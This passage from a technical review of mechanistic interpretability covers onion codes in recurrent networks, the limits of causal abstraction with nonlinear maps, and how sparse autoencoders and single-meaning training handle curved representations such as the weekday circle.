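The scales have to shrink fast enough for each token to outweigh all the later ones together. If each scale is γ times the one before, the later scales add up to less than γ/(1 − γ) times the current one, which is below 1 when γ < 1/2. Csordás and colleagues built a simplified model with γ = 0.4, and all five of their training runs reached perfect accuracy. The ninth token then has a scale of 0.4⁸, or about 0.0007. The GRUs could use onion codes even with 16-bit numbers with only two or three significant digits, perhaps because many coordinates store the same information.

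Ordinary probes, including nonlinear ones, miss this code. In the 64-unit networks, a linear probe recovered the whole sequence 1% of the time and a small multilayer network 4%. A recurrent probe recovered it 25% of the time without feedback and 98% when it received its own previous outputs, which let it remove tokens from the code one at a time.

An onion code is still easy to interpret for someone who knows the format, since it contains only a list of tokens. Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, points out more generally that every part of a representation could correspond to an interpretable feature even if the format is more complicated than a linear one.

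### What the dependence on size suggests

The table suggests that networks stack tokens at different magnitudes when they are short of dimensions. A linear code has to distinguish 270 combinations of symbol and position (30 × 9), and the smallest networks have only 48 or 64 dimensions. An onion code needs only 30 distinguishable directions.

A shortage of dimensions cannot be the whole explanation, though. Csordás and colleagues also trained networks that did not receive their own outputs while repeating. These networks could not peel off tokens, and they did not learn onion codes at any size. The 64-unit version still repeated the sequences almost perfectly, and swapping the linear subspaces that encode pairs of tokens worked 95% of the time. A linear code therefore fits into 64 dimensions, but networks of that size learned the onion code when feedback made it possible. With 48 units, the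 network without feedback did poorly, while the one with feedback reached 95% accuracy, so onion codes seem to help when space is very tight.

Csordás and colleagues suggest that large language models may be under similar pressure, despite having far more dimensions. They suspect that transformers could learn onion codes but did not test this. However, an onion code suits only tasks that use the items in order or in reverse order, and a transformer has less need to pack a sequence into one vector because its attention heads can retrieve information from earlier tokens.

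An intervention can succeed even if it assumes the wrong code, as the bottom row of the table shows. Changing a token at its own magnitude works 94% of the time in the 1,024-unit network, even though that network has a separate linear subspace for each position. Csordás and colleagues think the intervention works because the network's gates also close in order, which a set of scales can imitate.

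### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a framework for deciding whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. It requires a map from the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables, such that changing an internal state has the same effect as making the corresponding change to the algorithm's variables.

For example, a network might receive two pairs of objects and have to decide whether both pairs match or both differ. A natural algorithm computes a separate variable for whether each pair matches, then compares the two variables. To test for the first variable, researchers run the network on two inputs and copy the part of its state that supposedly holds this variable from one run into the other. If both pairs match in the receiving run's input but the first pair differs in the other input, the receiving run's answer should change from yes to no.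 Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

Researchers choose the part to copy by means of a reversible function φ, called an alignment map:

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h), with the variable's coordinates taken from φ(h*))

Here h is the original state, h* is the state from the other input and h′ is the result. If φ leaves the state unchanged, the variable has to be a set of neurons. If φ is a rotation, the variable can be any linear subspace. Csordás and colleagues used a rotation to test for one subspace per position. The definition of causal abstraction also allows nonlinear maps, including one that separates the layers of an onion representation.

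*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with this freedom, some map matches a network to any algorithm for the task it solves, so every such algorithm passes the test. The proof assumes that every layer keeps different inputs distinct and that, for every possible output, each layer has a state that produces it. It also requires two technical conditions, on the number of inputs and on whether the algorithm fits into the network. A state that identifies its input contains enough information to compute any variable in the algorithm. A flexible enough map can therefore compute the variable itself, then choose a state that makes the network give the required answer.

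The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, but Sutter and colleagues also tested networks that do not. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". They tested Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters, and only the larger ones learned the task. With a nonlinear map, however, they could match an algorithm for the task to models of every size. The match was perfect even in untrained models with random weights.

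The 410-million-parameter model began to do the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer nonlinear map gave near-perfect results from the start of training. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's own. This makes linear maps look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify that intuition. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may have learned part of the task too.

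A search with linear maps would miss an onion code, while a search with unrestricted nonlinear maps would find almost anything, a problem the paper calls the non-linear representation dilemma. The evidence for onions in GRUs largely avoids this problem because the intervention uses only one vector per symbol and a simple formula for the scales. In the 64-unit networks that were trained without feedback and used linear codes, the intervention worked only 41% of the time.

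### Linear maps can also mislead

The test can mislead even when it is restricted to linear maps. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear map can combine two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs and one that changes the output, and make them look like one variable.

Their example is an absurd rule of grammar in which a man "is" and a woman "are". Take a normal language model and add a neuron that is −1 for a male subject and +1 for a female one, but has no connections to later layers. The model behaves exactly as before. Suppose it also has a number coordinate that leads to "is" when negative and "are" when positive, and that this coordinate is −0.5 for both "the man" and "the woman". The states are then

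man: (−1, −0.5)  woman: (1, −0.5)

Copying the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) from the woman's state into the man's adds (1, 1) to the man's state and gives (0, 0.5), so the model continues with "are". The intervention itself created this connection between gender and the verb, though the result looks as though gender controls the verb.

The researchers tested whether this happens in practice using maps that rotate the state and then apply an invertible linear transformation to only two coordinates. In Pythia 1B, one such map made the subject's gender control the verb's number.

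The result for addition is more worrying because the variable is plausible. Adding 27 and 64 requires carrying a one, unlike adding 18 and 11. If Llama 3.1 8B has a variable for the carry, copying it from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone had failed to find this variable, but the slightly more flexible maps succeeded. Within the two dimensions they found, however, the direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. Deleting both dimensions lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%.

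Models can sometimes compensate for a deleted component, so the deletion alone does not prove that Llama leaves these dimensions unused. Together with the right angle, though, the deletion is good evidence against this supposed carry variable. Llama might still represent the carry nonlinearly.

The swaps between sums and months by Feucht and colleagues could have had the same problem, but their variables transferred between tasks with separately learned subspaces, which false variables would be unlikely to do.

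### Limiting the map and testing it on new cases

One answer to the dilemma is to limit how much the map can do. Probes have the same problem, because a powerful probe can learn a task itself instead of revealing what the network has learned. A common check is to train the same probe on a control task with arbitrary answers. If it does equally well there, its success on the real task is little evidence of what the network has learned.

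*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) shows why nonlinear probes need a control task. It studies function vectors, which make a language model perform a task when added to its activations. On a task about the colours of objects, a nonlinear probe had the right answer among its top ten guesses 82–88% of the time in six models. The probe also scored 88–99% on the control task, so the first result does not count as a success.

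*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) proposes that constraints in a model's architecture explain why linear probes work so well, and this may also be a principled reason to prefer linear maps. Even if the theory is right, a general tendency towards linear codes would not show that every variable has one.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, rely instead on generalisation. They connect the theorem to an old philosophical debate, in which Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, if any mapping is allowed, almost any physical system implements almost any program. Geiger and colleagues accept that even a contrived map shows how to control a network, so they are willing to say that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense. But they think a good explanation should also predict what the network will do in new situations.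 For instance, if an algorithm explains how a child has learned to compare pairs of shapes and faces, it should also predict how the child compares pairs of arrows.

The nonlinear maps did badly by this standard. When Sutter and colleagues tested one on names it had not seen in training, its accuracy was low. Geiger and colleagues also note that some of the maps that the theorem guarantees were hard to learn. For one algorithm in the task with two pairs, accuracy stayed near 50% even with a nonlinear map.

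The false variables in *Parasite Features* worked on held-out test examples because the two directions existed for those examples too, so success on held-out examples does not show that a variable is real. A convincing case for a nonlinear variable would therefore need a restricted map that fails on random networks and works on new kinds of input, as well as evidence that the model normally uses what the map finds.

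### Evidence from large pretrained models

Geiger and colleagues wrote that there was no known example of a nonlinear representation of a causal variable in a pretrained large language model. The sentence remains in a revision that cites work from 2026. They regard the weekday circles as multidimensional linear features, so they do not count them as exceptions.

Similarly, the September 2026 survey by Lee and colleagues includes a table of counterexamples to the linear representation hypothesis that lists onion codes only in GRUs. For pretrained language models, the table lists mostly circles and spirals, including a spiral for the periodic table in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Several papers from 2026 describe something nonlinear in pretrained models, but most do not show that a model uses a nonlinear code.

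*Steerable but Not Decodable* comes fairly close to showing a code that no linear subspace captures. It identified ten combinations of model and task in which a function vector changed the model's behaviour but standard methods of reading the activations could not recover the answer. A nonlinear probe recovered it in five of the ten, after allowing for a control task. However, the standard methods apply the model's own output weights with little or no adjustment, so their failure does not rule out a different linear code.

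*Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) examined how language models represent instructions and found that the effects of interventions in different layers did not combine linearly. This is limited evidence for a nonlinear code, because transformer layers are themselves nonlinear, so two interventions can interact in this way even if every variable has its own direction.

*Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) reports evidence that the length of an activation vector carries information about a word's depth in a sentence's grammatical structure. The paper calls this a working hypothesis and limits it to transformers that rescale activations in a particular way. Claiming that a network uses an onion code is much stronger, because an onion code uses magnitude to stack several items in the same dimensions.

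Other results suggest that nonlinear methods often add little. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) compared linear and nonlinear probes for finding subspaces to steer Llama 3 8B towards or away from various personas. The two kinds of probe worked about equally well, except that the nonlinear probe was roughly 50% better at strengthening a Chinese persona.

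*Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (Kim, 2026) makes the most direct claim of a counterexample, reporting a nonlinear feature that controls one behaviour of Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Kim's map is of the same flexible kind that Sutter and colleagues fitted to random networks, so the result could count as a clear exception only if the map failed on a random network.

As of late 2026, nobody has shown that a large pretrained language model uses an onion code, and Kim's result is the main challenge to the broader statement by Geiger and colleagues. The lack of examples is only moderate evidence that such codes are rare, because most researchers search with linear probes, sparse autoencoders and rotations, which can miss them. In the 64-unit GRUs, a linear probe and a search for linear subspaces both failed almost completely. Csordás and colleagues found the onion code only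 after they looked at the gates and guessed the format.

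## What sparse autoencoders recover of a curved representation

Sparse autoencoders rebuild activations from single directions, but researchers used them to find both the weekday circle and the counting curve. Engels and colleagues clustered an autoencoder's directions, and Gurnee and colleagues started from ten features that each covered a range of character counts. No single feature showed the shape in either case. An autoencoder could keep a curve whole, break it into pieces or lose it, and which of these happens depends a lot on how many directions can be active at once.

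### Covering a circle with directions

Suppose a dictionary has n directions evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. If only one can be active at a time, the reconstruction error is largest for points halfway between neighboring directions, at an angle of π/n from each. The nearest multiple of either direction is sin(π/n) away from such a point. If two can be active, every point on the circle is a weighted sum of the directions on either side of it, so there is no error.

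| Directions | Worst error with one active | Worst error with two active | Average total strength with two active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.71 | 0 | 1.27 |
| 7 | 0.43 | 0 | 1.07 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0 | 1.01 |

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct the weekdays with seven directions, even if only one is active at a time, because each day can have its own direction and there may be no points between the days to reconstruct.

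The number of active directions matters more when a feature fills more dimensions. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) proves that if a feature has d dimensions and only k directions can be active, with k below d, the dictionary needs at least on the order of (1/ε)^((d−k)/k) directions to keep the error below ε. For a six-dimensional feature, halving the error multiplies this minimum by 32 with one active direction and by 2 with three. If six directions can be active, a dictionary of six is enough for any accuracy. The result applies to features that fill a region of their space, so it doesn't cover a thin curve that winds through six dimensions.

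### Why more pieces can lower the loss

Four directions can rebuild the circle exactly, but adding more lowers the penalty on their total strength. If the four directions are at right angles, the point halfway between two neighbours needs a strength of 0.71 on each, or 1.41 in total. A new direction pointing at that point needs a strength of only 1. The last column of the table gives the average total around the circle for n directions, which is tan(π/n)/(π/n). Most of the saving comes from the first few extra directions.

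Dalili and Mahdavi prove that in any number of dimensions above one, adding another direction inside a feature's subspace lowers the average loss, even if perpendicular directions already span it. On the circle, the penalty makes both strengths slightly too small at the point halfway between the two perpendicular directions, so the leftover error points along the diagonal. Adding a little strength on a diagonal direction reduces the squared error by 1.41λ per unit of strength and increases the penalty by only λ per unit.

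Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained sparse autoencoders that divided a circle into finer and finer arcs as the dictionary grew. The loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of directions.

The proof does not cover TopK autoencoders, which keep only the k strongest features and do not penalize their strength. However, the limit of k features can have a similar effect, because using one direction instead of two for a point on the circle leaves room for another feature.

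### Capture, shattering and dilution

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues give names to the possible outcomes. In their model of activations as sums of points from several manifolds, an autoencoder captures a manifold if one fixed group S of directions, no larger than the dimension of the manifold's subspace, rebuilds every point m to within a small error ε:

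‖m − Σ zᵢ(m)dᵢ‖ ≤ ε, adding only over the directions dᵢ in S

The autoencoder tiles the manifold if different directions cover different stretches of it. Bhalla and colleagues call this shattering when the stretches hardly overlap, and dilution when several partly redundant directions cover each stretch.

| | Directions for the whole manifold | Directions active at one point |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | At most as many as its subspace has dimensions | The whole group |
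| Shattering | Many | One or very few |
| Dilution | Many | Several, changing gradually along the manifold |

One theorem shows that an autoencoder with low reconstruction error captures a manifold under two conditions. The dictionary must contain k directions that span the manifold's k-dimensional subspace, and the absolute dot product of any two directions in the dictionary must be below 1/(2k − 1). For a circle, k is 2 and the limit is 1/3. Any three directions in a plane include two with an absolute dot product of at least 1/2, so a dictionary that meets the conditions cannot have a third direction in the circle's plane. The theorem therefore guarantees capture only when there are no spare directions for tiling, but the sparsity penalty favors adding them during training. The theorem also assumes an ideal procedure for choosing the active directions and allows negative strengths, which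 a ReLU encoder cannot produce.

To see what training does in practice, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial activations from 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres, helices and line segments. Each activation was the sum of points from four of these manifolds in a 128-dimensional space. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 directions to rebuild these sums, allowing between 3 and 25 active directions.

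The autoencoders shattered the manifolds when they had the fewest active directions and diluted them when they had the most. Small groups of directions rebuilt individual manifolds best when the autoencoders had about four active directions. Even this setting could not rebuild every manifold exactly, because it averages one direction per manifold and most of these manifolds need at least two.

### Manifolds in Llama

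Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 directions each. They analysed the autoencoders that explained more than 85% of the variance in the activations. The manifolds they tested included colours, temperatures, ages, weekdays and years.

For each manifold, they added directions one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The total variance explained kept rising well after the number of directions exceeded the number of dimensions the manifold occupies, then levelled off. They conclude that these autoencoders dilute manifolds. But the published curve is an average over manifolds and types of autoencoder, so it could hide individual cases of capture.

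Most of the features were active over a limited range, and their activation rose and fell smoothly. For calendar years, most autoencoders learned some features for the decade and others for the last digit. A last-digit feature is active once every ten years, so it covers many separate points on a timeline but only one stretch of a circle with period 10, like the one Kantamneni and Tegmark found for numbers.

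### Regrouping features by how they fire

If an autoencoder splits a manifold, researchers can try to reassemble it. Cosine similarity, which Engels and colleagues used, can miss related features. Two directions that capture a circle may be perpendicular, and directions that cover distant parts of a curve may have little in common. Bhalla and colleagues instead look at which features are active together, using the Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets:

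p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

Here sᵢ is +1 if feature i is active and −1 if it is not, and hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active. Jᵢⱼ measures the link between features i and j after allowing for all the others. Links should be positive between features that capture a manifold together, because they are active at the same time, and negative between features that shatter a manifold, because one being active makes the others unlikely to be. An algorithm therefore groups features with strong links of either sign, and the researchers check that each group's activations occupy only a few dimensions.

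They compared five measures of similarity on nine features, three each for colours, weekdays and temperatures. The Ising links and a simpler measure, the probability that one feature is active given that another is, separated the three concepts most clearly, while cosine similarity did not separate them. The test was small, and Engels and colleagues found circles using cosine similarity, so the result shows only that cosine similarity is unreliable.

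The Ising method, applied to a whole dictionary, found the manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias without labels, as well as a previously undescribed one for how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is. Bhalla and colleagues still call regrouping a workaround. Dilution produces a mixture of positive and negative links and no clear groups, so the method is weakest in the situation they found in Llama.

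### Unstable dictionaries

Autoencoders that differ only in their random starting weights often learn different features from the same activations. Bhalla and colleagues argue that manifolds could explain this, because there are many equally good ways to tile a curve with features. They compared different types of autoencoder trained on Llama and found that individual directions matched poorly, but the positions that the features jointly gave to points on a manifold agreed closely.

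Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, isolated the effect of the starting weights by training 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the feature. The features that almost never reappeared still spanned similar subspaces in different runs, which fits the argument.

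But a simple circle could not produce instability by this measure. If four or more evenly spaced directions cover a circle, any rotation leaves each within 45° of one of the old directions, which means a cosine of at least 0.71. The unstable features also spanned about 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, far more than any one concept is likely to need. Many of them responded to superficial details such as substrings and punctuation, and removing them had little effect on the model's predictions. So autoencoders seem to describe the same subspace in different ways, but there is little evidence that manifolds for concepts such as weekdays are the main reason.

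### Steering with one piece of a curve

Bhalla and colleagues also use manifolds to explain why steering with a single feature often works badly. On the weekday circle, for example, Monday is at (1, 0) and Thursday is at (−0.90, 0.43). Adding Thursday's direction to Monday at full strength gives (0.10, 0.43), which lies between Tuesday and Wednesday and less than halfway from the centre to the circle. Adding twice as much gives (−0.80, 0.87), which lies between Wednesday and Thursday and outside the circle. Reaching Thursday exactly requires removing Monday as well.

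This argument is plausible and agrees with the earlier findings that steering in a straight line distorts a model's predictions. But Bhalla and colleagues did not test how much curvature contributes to the poor performance of single features. Many concepts people try to steer are not obviously curved, and a feature could also fail because its label is inaccurate or because the model does not use it.

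### When larger dictionaries crowd onto a few curves

A direction used to tile a common manifold can't be used for a rarer feature. Michaud and colleagues worked out when this would become a serious waste. They assume that the i-th most common feature occurs with frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the loss on a feature falls as n^−β when n directions are used for it. Training then divides N directions between the features to minimise the total loss. Another direction for a common manifold slightly improves the reconstruction of many inputs, while a direction for a rare feature greatly improves the reconstruction of a few.

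If β is greater than α, the number of features that the autoencoder finds grows in proportion to the dictionary size N. If β is smaller, it grows only in proportion to N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as large finds only about five times as many features. One manifold can be enough to keep the number of features found far below the dictionary size. In a simulation where the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were ordinary directions, a dictionary of 100 million directions found only 3 million features.

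Michaud and colleagues measured β by training autoencoders on artificial manifolds. On hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05, and the loss was still falling with 10,000 directions. But when they let the points' distance from the centre vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving after about two directions per dimension, enough for one each way along every axis.

The encoder probably explains the difference, because each feature becomes active when a dot product passes a fixed threshold. At radius 1, a feature with a threshold of 0.95 is active only for points within 18° of its direction. At radius 2, the same feature is active for all points within 62°, and at radius 0.5 it is never active. A few broad directions therefore work at every distance from the centre, unlike narrow tiles, which work well at only one.

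Distance from the centre varies in real models if it represents intensity, as it seems to in GPT-2's circles. This is a good reason to doubt that manifolds take up most of a large dictionary, but Michaud and colleagues leave the question open because they don't know α or β for real activations. They suggest an α of 0.5 to 0.7, based on how quickly the frequencies of real autoencoder features fall. However, they measured slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, and by their formula the slope should be −(1 + α), which would make α negative.

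They also looked for crowding directly by checking for nearly parallel directions, which would be common if thousands of directions shared one low-dimensional curve. In autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, few directions had such close neighbours. More did in InceptionV1, an image classifier, but some of those could be duplicates. The evidence therefore supports moderate tiling, like that seen in Llama, better than runaway crowding.

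### Reconstruction error across 68 layers

Even a very large dictionary may not rebuild a curved manifold well. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, examined 844 public autoencoders covering all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B. For a given number of active features, they describe the reconstruction error with n directions as

error = A·n^−s + B

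The exponent s measures how quickly the error falls as the dictionary grows, and B is the error that would remain however large the dictionary became. Most layers had autoencoders of only two sizes, too few to estimate B, so the researchers first fitted s with B set to zero.

They then compared s with two measures of the shape of each layer's activations. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways in which nearby activations vary, and curvature is how far they depart from a flat surface. In the 9B model, curvature alone accounted for 93% of the variation in s between layers, and intrinsic dimension alone for 81%. Larger dictionaries tended to help less in layers with higher curvature or intrinsic dimension.

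Geometry changes steadily with depth, so depth alone could have explained these results. To check, Zaher and colleagues left blocks of neighbouring layers out of the fit and then predicted s for them. The two geometric measures together gave an R² of 0.83 in one model and 0.96 in the other, better than any curve based on depth alone.

Curvature and intrinsic dimension also rise and fall together in real models, so the researchers varied them separately in 150 artificial manifolds, allowing the autoencoders 32 active directions. Among the manifolds with at least seven dimensions, intrinsic dimension accounted for 82% of the variation in how quickly reconstruction improved as dictionaries grew, and curvature for only 9%. Curvature accounted for 51% of the variation in the error left with the largest dictionary, and intrinsic dimension for 23%. The autoencoders rebuilt the flat manifolds almost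 perfectly.

It is less certain that curvature leaves a permanent error in Gemma. Only six layers, three in each model, had autoencoders of enough different sizes to estimate B. In both models, B was higher in the layers with more curvature and more dimensions, but three layers would fall in that order by chance one time in six.

The measurements also describe all of a layer's activations together, so they do not show that any particular concept causes the error. A flat weekday circle would cause no error if the autoencoder could use two directions at once. Curvature causes error when a manifold bends through more dimensions than the autoencoder has active directions.

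### Probing for a manifold with labels

Several methods from 2026 look for manifolds directly. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, extends the ordinary linear probe. For release dates, Modell's Manifold Probe learns which function of the year to predict as well as the direction that predicts it, by minimising the average of

(f(z) − w·x − b)²

Here z is the year, x is the activation, and w and b are the weights and offset of a linear probe. The function f must be smooth, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that the probe can't succeed by predicting a constant. After finding the best function, the probe looks for the next best one that is uncorrelated with it, and so on. A second regression finds the direction uₖ that the model uses for each function, which gives the curve

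φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …

For a weekday circle, the two functions would be a cosine and a sine.

Modell applied the probe to Llama 2 7B, using the release dates of 29,503 songs, films and books and the locations of 17,381 places in the United States. The best function for time was almost the year itself, but the model also encoded other functions linearly. Modell then rotated the functions to make them easier to interpret, and some of the rotated functions picked out individual decades or, for places, individual states.

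In a steering test, Modell added 100 times φ(z) to the activation at the end of a work's title. This made the model more likely to give a release year near the target, with the strongest effects around layers 8 and 14 and no effect from layer 20 onwards. The curve therefore contains directions that affect the answer. The test is weaker evidence that the model uses the curve's shape, because it did not remove the original year or compare the curve with a straight line.

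The probe may need tens of thousands of labelled examples for a large model. Someone also has to choose the concept in advance, so the probe can only map manifolds that researchers already suspect exist.

### Dictionaries made of subspaces

The other approach keeps the unsupervised search but replaces each direction in the dictionary with a small subspace, or block. The sparsity limit applies to the number of active blocks, so a block counts once however many of its coordinates are active. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) calls such autoencoders block-sparse featurizers. On artificial manifolds, single blocks recovered individual manifolds with an R² of 0.93 to 0.97, compared with about 0.53 for a TopK autoencoder.

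Researchers found that a well-known set of neurons in InceptionV1 that detect curved lines all read from one continuous manifold. Each neuron responds to a range of orientations, so researchers had been looking at separate pieces of a single variable.

Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, made a fairer comparison by also regrouping the directions of an ordinary autoencoder after training. Single directions recovered artificial features with an average R² of 0.36, compared with 0.65 for the best regrouping method and 0.77 for blocks. When features tended to occur together, the score for regrouping fell to 0.59, while the score for blocks stayed at 0.77.

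Jerpelea and Ananthram found that some features were still split between two blocks, each holding different dimensions of the same shape, even when there were exactly as many blocks as features. With twice as many active blocks as features present, every feature was split. A new rule that makes overlapping blocks compete raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77% to 90%.

Dalili and Mahdavi trained a similar autoencoder on language models, with groups of up to six dimensions each. In Mistral 7B, a single group contained all twelve months in a ring. In GPT-2, a group that detected a family of concepts, such as weekdays, also identified which member was present with 86% accuracy, compared with 69% for the best ordinary autoencoder with the same number of directions. However, reconstruction was slightly worse, and automatically written descriptions predicted the groups' activity less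 well. One group can cover days, months, years and seasons, which makes it harder to describe than a feature for Monday.

### Complete reconstruction, incomplete explanation

When an autoencoder loses part of a curve, the loss shows up in its reconstruction error. Tiling, where each feature covers only part of the curve, is harder to notice because the features together can reconstruct the curve accurately. For the weekdays and colours in Llama, Bhalla and colleagues recovered the continuous shape by projecting activations onto the directions of just three features per concept, although each feature alone showed only part of it.

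Whether this counts as a failure depends on what researchers want to know. A feature for Monday works well for detecting Mondays, but someone who reads a dictionary one feature at a time could find seven sensible weekday labels and never learn that the model represents the days in a ring. Finding the ring requires examining the features together, and no current method reliably identifies which ones belong together without labels. Low reconstruction error and a clear description for every feature are therefore not enough to show that researchers have found the variables a model uses.

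## What training for single-meaning units does to a circle

A monosemanticity constraint acts during training, so it can change a circle itself, unlike a sparse autoencoder, which can cover the circle with features after training but leaves the model unchanged. Depending on what the constraint penalises, the network might replace the circle with units that researchers can interpret one at a time, or keep the circle because it already satisfies the constraint. Most of the direct evidence comes from very small networks, and nobody seems to have published a search for circles or curves in a language model trained this way.

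### One circle under three constraints

Suppose a network stores the weekday circle in two units, one equal to cos θ and the other to sin θ. The network could instead use seven units, each equal to 1 on its own day and 0 on the others. It is debatable whether the cosine unit has a single meaning. The unit holds one quantity, but it is positive on Monday, Tuesday and Sunday and negative on the other four days, so it doesn't stand for any one day. Training can't penalise ambiguity directly, so a constraint has to penalise something measurable.

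An orthogonality rule pushes the directions of different features towards right angles. The circle's two units are already at right angles, so the rule leaves the circle intact. A softer rule might only require units to be uncorrelated. The two units also meet this requirement, because cos θ sin θ averages zero over the seven days, even though they are far from independent.

An activation penalty adds up the absolute values of the units. On the circle, |cos θ| + |sin θ| averages 4/π, or about 1.27. With one unit per day the total is always 1, so a network with seven units available can lower the penalty by about a fifth, and the penalty favours tiling, as it does in autoencoders. A penalty on squared activations doesn't favour tiling, because cos²θ + sin²θ is also 1. The strictest rule allows only one active unit at a time, which makes the circle impossible because two units can then reach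 only four angles.

A weight penalty can favour the circle. Adding a fixed number of days rotates the circle by a fixed angle, which takes four weights, two for each output. With one unit per day, the same step takes seven weights, one connecting each day's unit to the unit for the later day. For months, the circle still takes four weights, while one unit per month takes twelve.

| What the constraint penalises | Circle in two units | One unit per day | Favours |
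|---|---|---|---|
| Directions that are not at right angles | No penalty | No penalty | Neither |
| Average sum of absolute activations | 1.27 | 1 | One unit per day |
| Average sum of squared activations | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| Nonzero weights for moving on by a fixed number of days | 4 | 7 | Circle |
| Total absolute size of those weights | At most 2.83 | 7 | Circle |

### How easily the comparison changes

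These sums are an illustration, not a finding about trained networks. They assume that the units can take negative values, that the network can't merge the rotation into a neighbouring step, and that it can't avoid the activation penalty by shrinking its activations and enlarging the weights applied to them.

ReLU neurons can't output negative values. A network could add 1 to both coordinates to keep them positive, but the rotation would then need two biases as well as four weights, or six parameters compared with seven. The average activation would rise from 1.27 to 2.

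The table also leaves out the weights needed to get days into and out of the code. On the circle, Monday has one nonzero coordinate and the other days have two, so writing the day takes 13 weights and reading it takes another 13. The seven separate units need only 7 for each. If the network moves the day forward n times between writing and reading it, the circle takes 26 + 4n weights in total and the separate units take 14 + 7n. The circle therefore uses fewer weights only when n is at least 5, or at least 3 for months.

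When a network adds two days that can both vary, a circle needs far fewer products than separate units do. The angle-sum identities need 4 products, while separate units need 49, one for each pair of days. For numbers modulo 59, each circle still needs 4, while separate units need 3,481. A weight penalty should therefore be more likely to preserve circles in networks that add than in networks that only store a day and read it back.

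### Modular addition with sparse weights

In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) trained a network to add modulo 59 under a penalty of this kind. They gave every neuron a position in a plane and penalised each connection by its length times the absolute value of its weight. This favours networks with few, short connections. During training they also swapped neurons within a layer when this shortened the connections.

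The network reached 100% accuracy and still used circles. It split into three parallel modules. The numbers formed two-dimensional circles in two of the modules and a three-dimensional bow tie in the third. Removing any one module lowered the accuracy to between 15% and 34%, so the network relied on all three together.

The penalty did make the circles easier to find. Nanda and colleagues needed a Fourier transform to see the circles in their network, but here each circle lay along individual units, as in the example with cos θ and sin θ. Liu and colleagues think the penalty on the embeddings probably caused this. Their explanation is plausible because rotating a set of weights changes the sum of their absolute values but not the sum of their squares. A penalty on absolute values can therefore align a circle with the units, while ordinary weight decay penalizes all rotations equally.

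Each number's embedding had only 32 coordinates, so the network could not have given each of the 59 numbers its own unit in that layer. The experiment therefore doesn't show that training would produce a circle when separate units are possible. Liu and colleagues plotted the embeddings of only one network in detail. For other random starts, they compared the wiring, which usually had an odd number of modules.

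For comparison, *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (Rangamani, 2025) studies a network trained with ordinary weight decay to add modulo 113. Although it had 256 hidden units, more than enough for one per number, the network used six frequencies and stored the numbers in about 12 dimensions, two for each frequency. Removing a single frequency left accuracy at 99.4% or higher, but removing four lowered it to 28%. The network with sparse wiring had much less redundancy. The penalty may explain this, but the two networks also differ in architecture and in the numbers they add.

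Ordinary training can produce units that each have a single meaning in terms of frequency. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) describes a network of 1,024 neurons that learned to add modulo 15. Each neuron's weights ended up with only one frequency. Each neuron is therefore monosemantic if labeled by frequency, but not if labeled by number, because it responds to many numbers. Both a circle and a set of tiles can satisfy the requirement of "one meaning per unit", depending on which labels are used.

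Chance also affects which circles appear. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024), the circles that survived training on modular addition tended to be the ones that were strongest at the start. Many of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained without a penalty did not use circles. Measuring a penalty's effect would therefore require training many networks with it and many without it, which nobody has yet done for modular addition.

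### Shapes that the penalty changed

Liu and colleagues also trained a network to combine the 24 ways of rearranging four objects. These rearrangements can be written as 3 × 3 matrices, and the trained network used nine embedding units, the same as the number of entries in each matrix. However, the best linear fit between the matrix entries and the embeddings left an error equal to 56% of the embeddings' total squared size, so the units were not just those entries in different coordinates.

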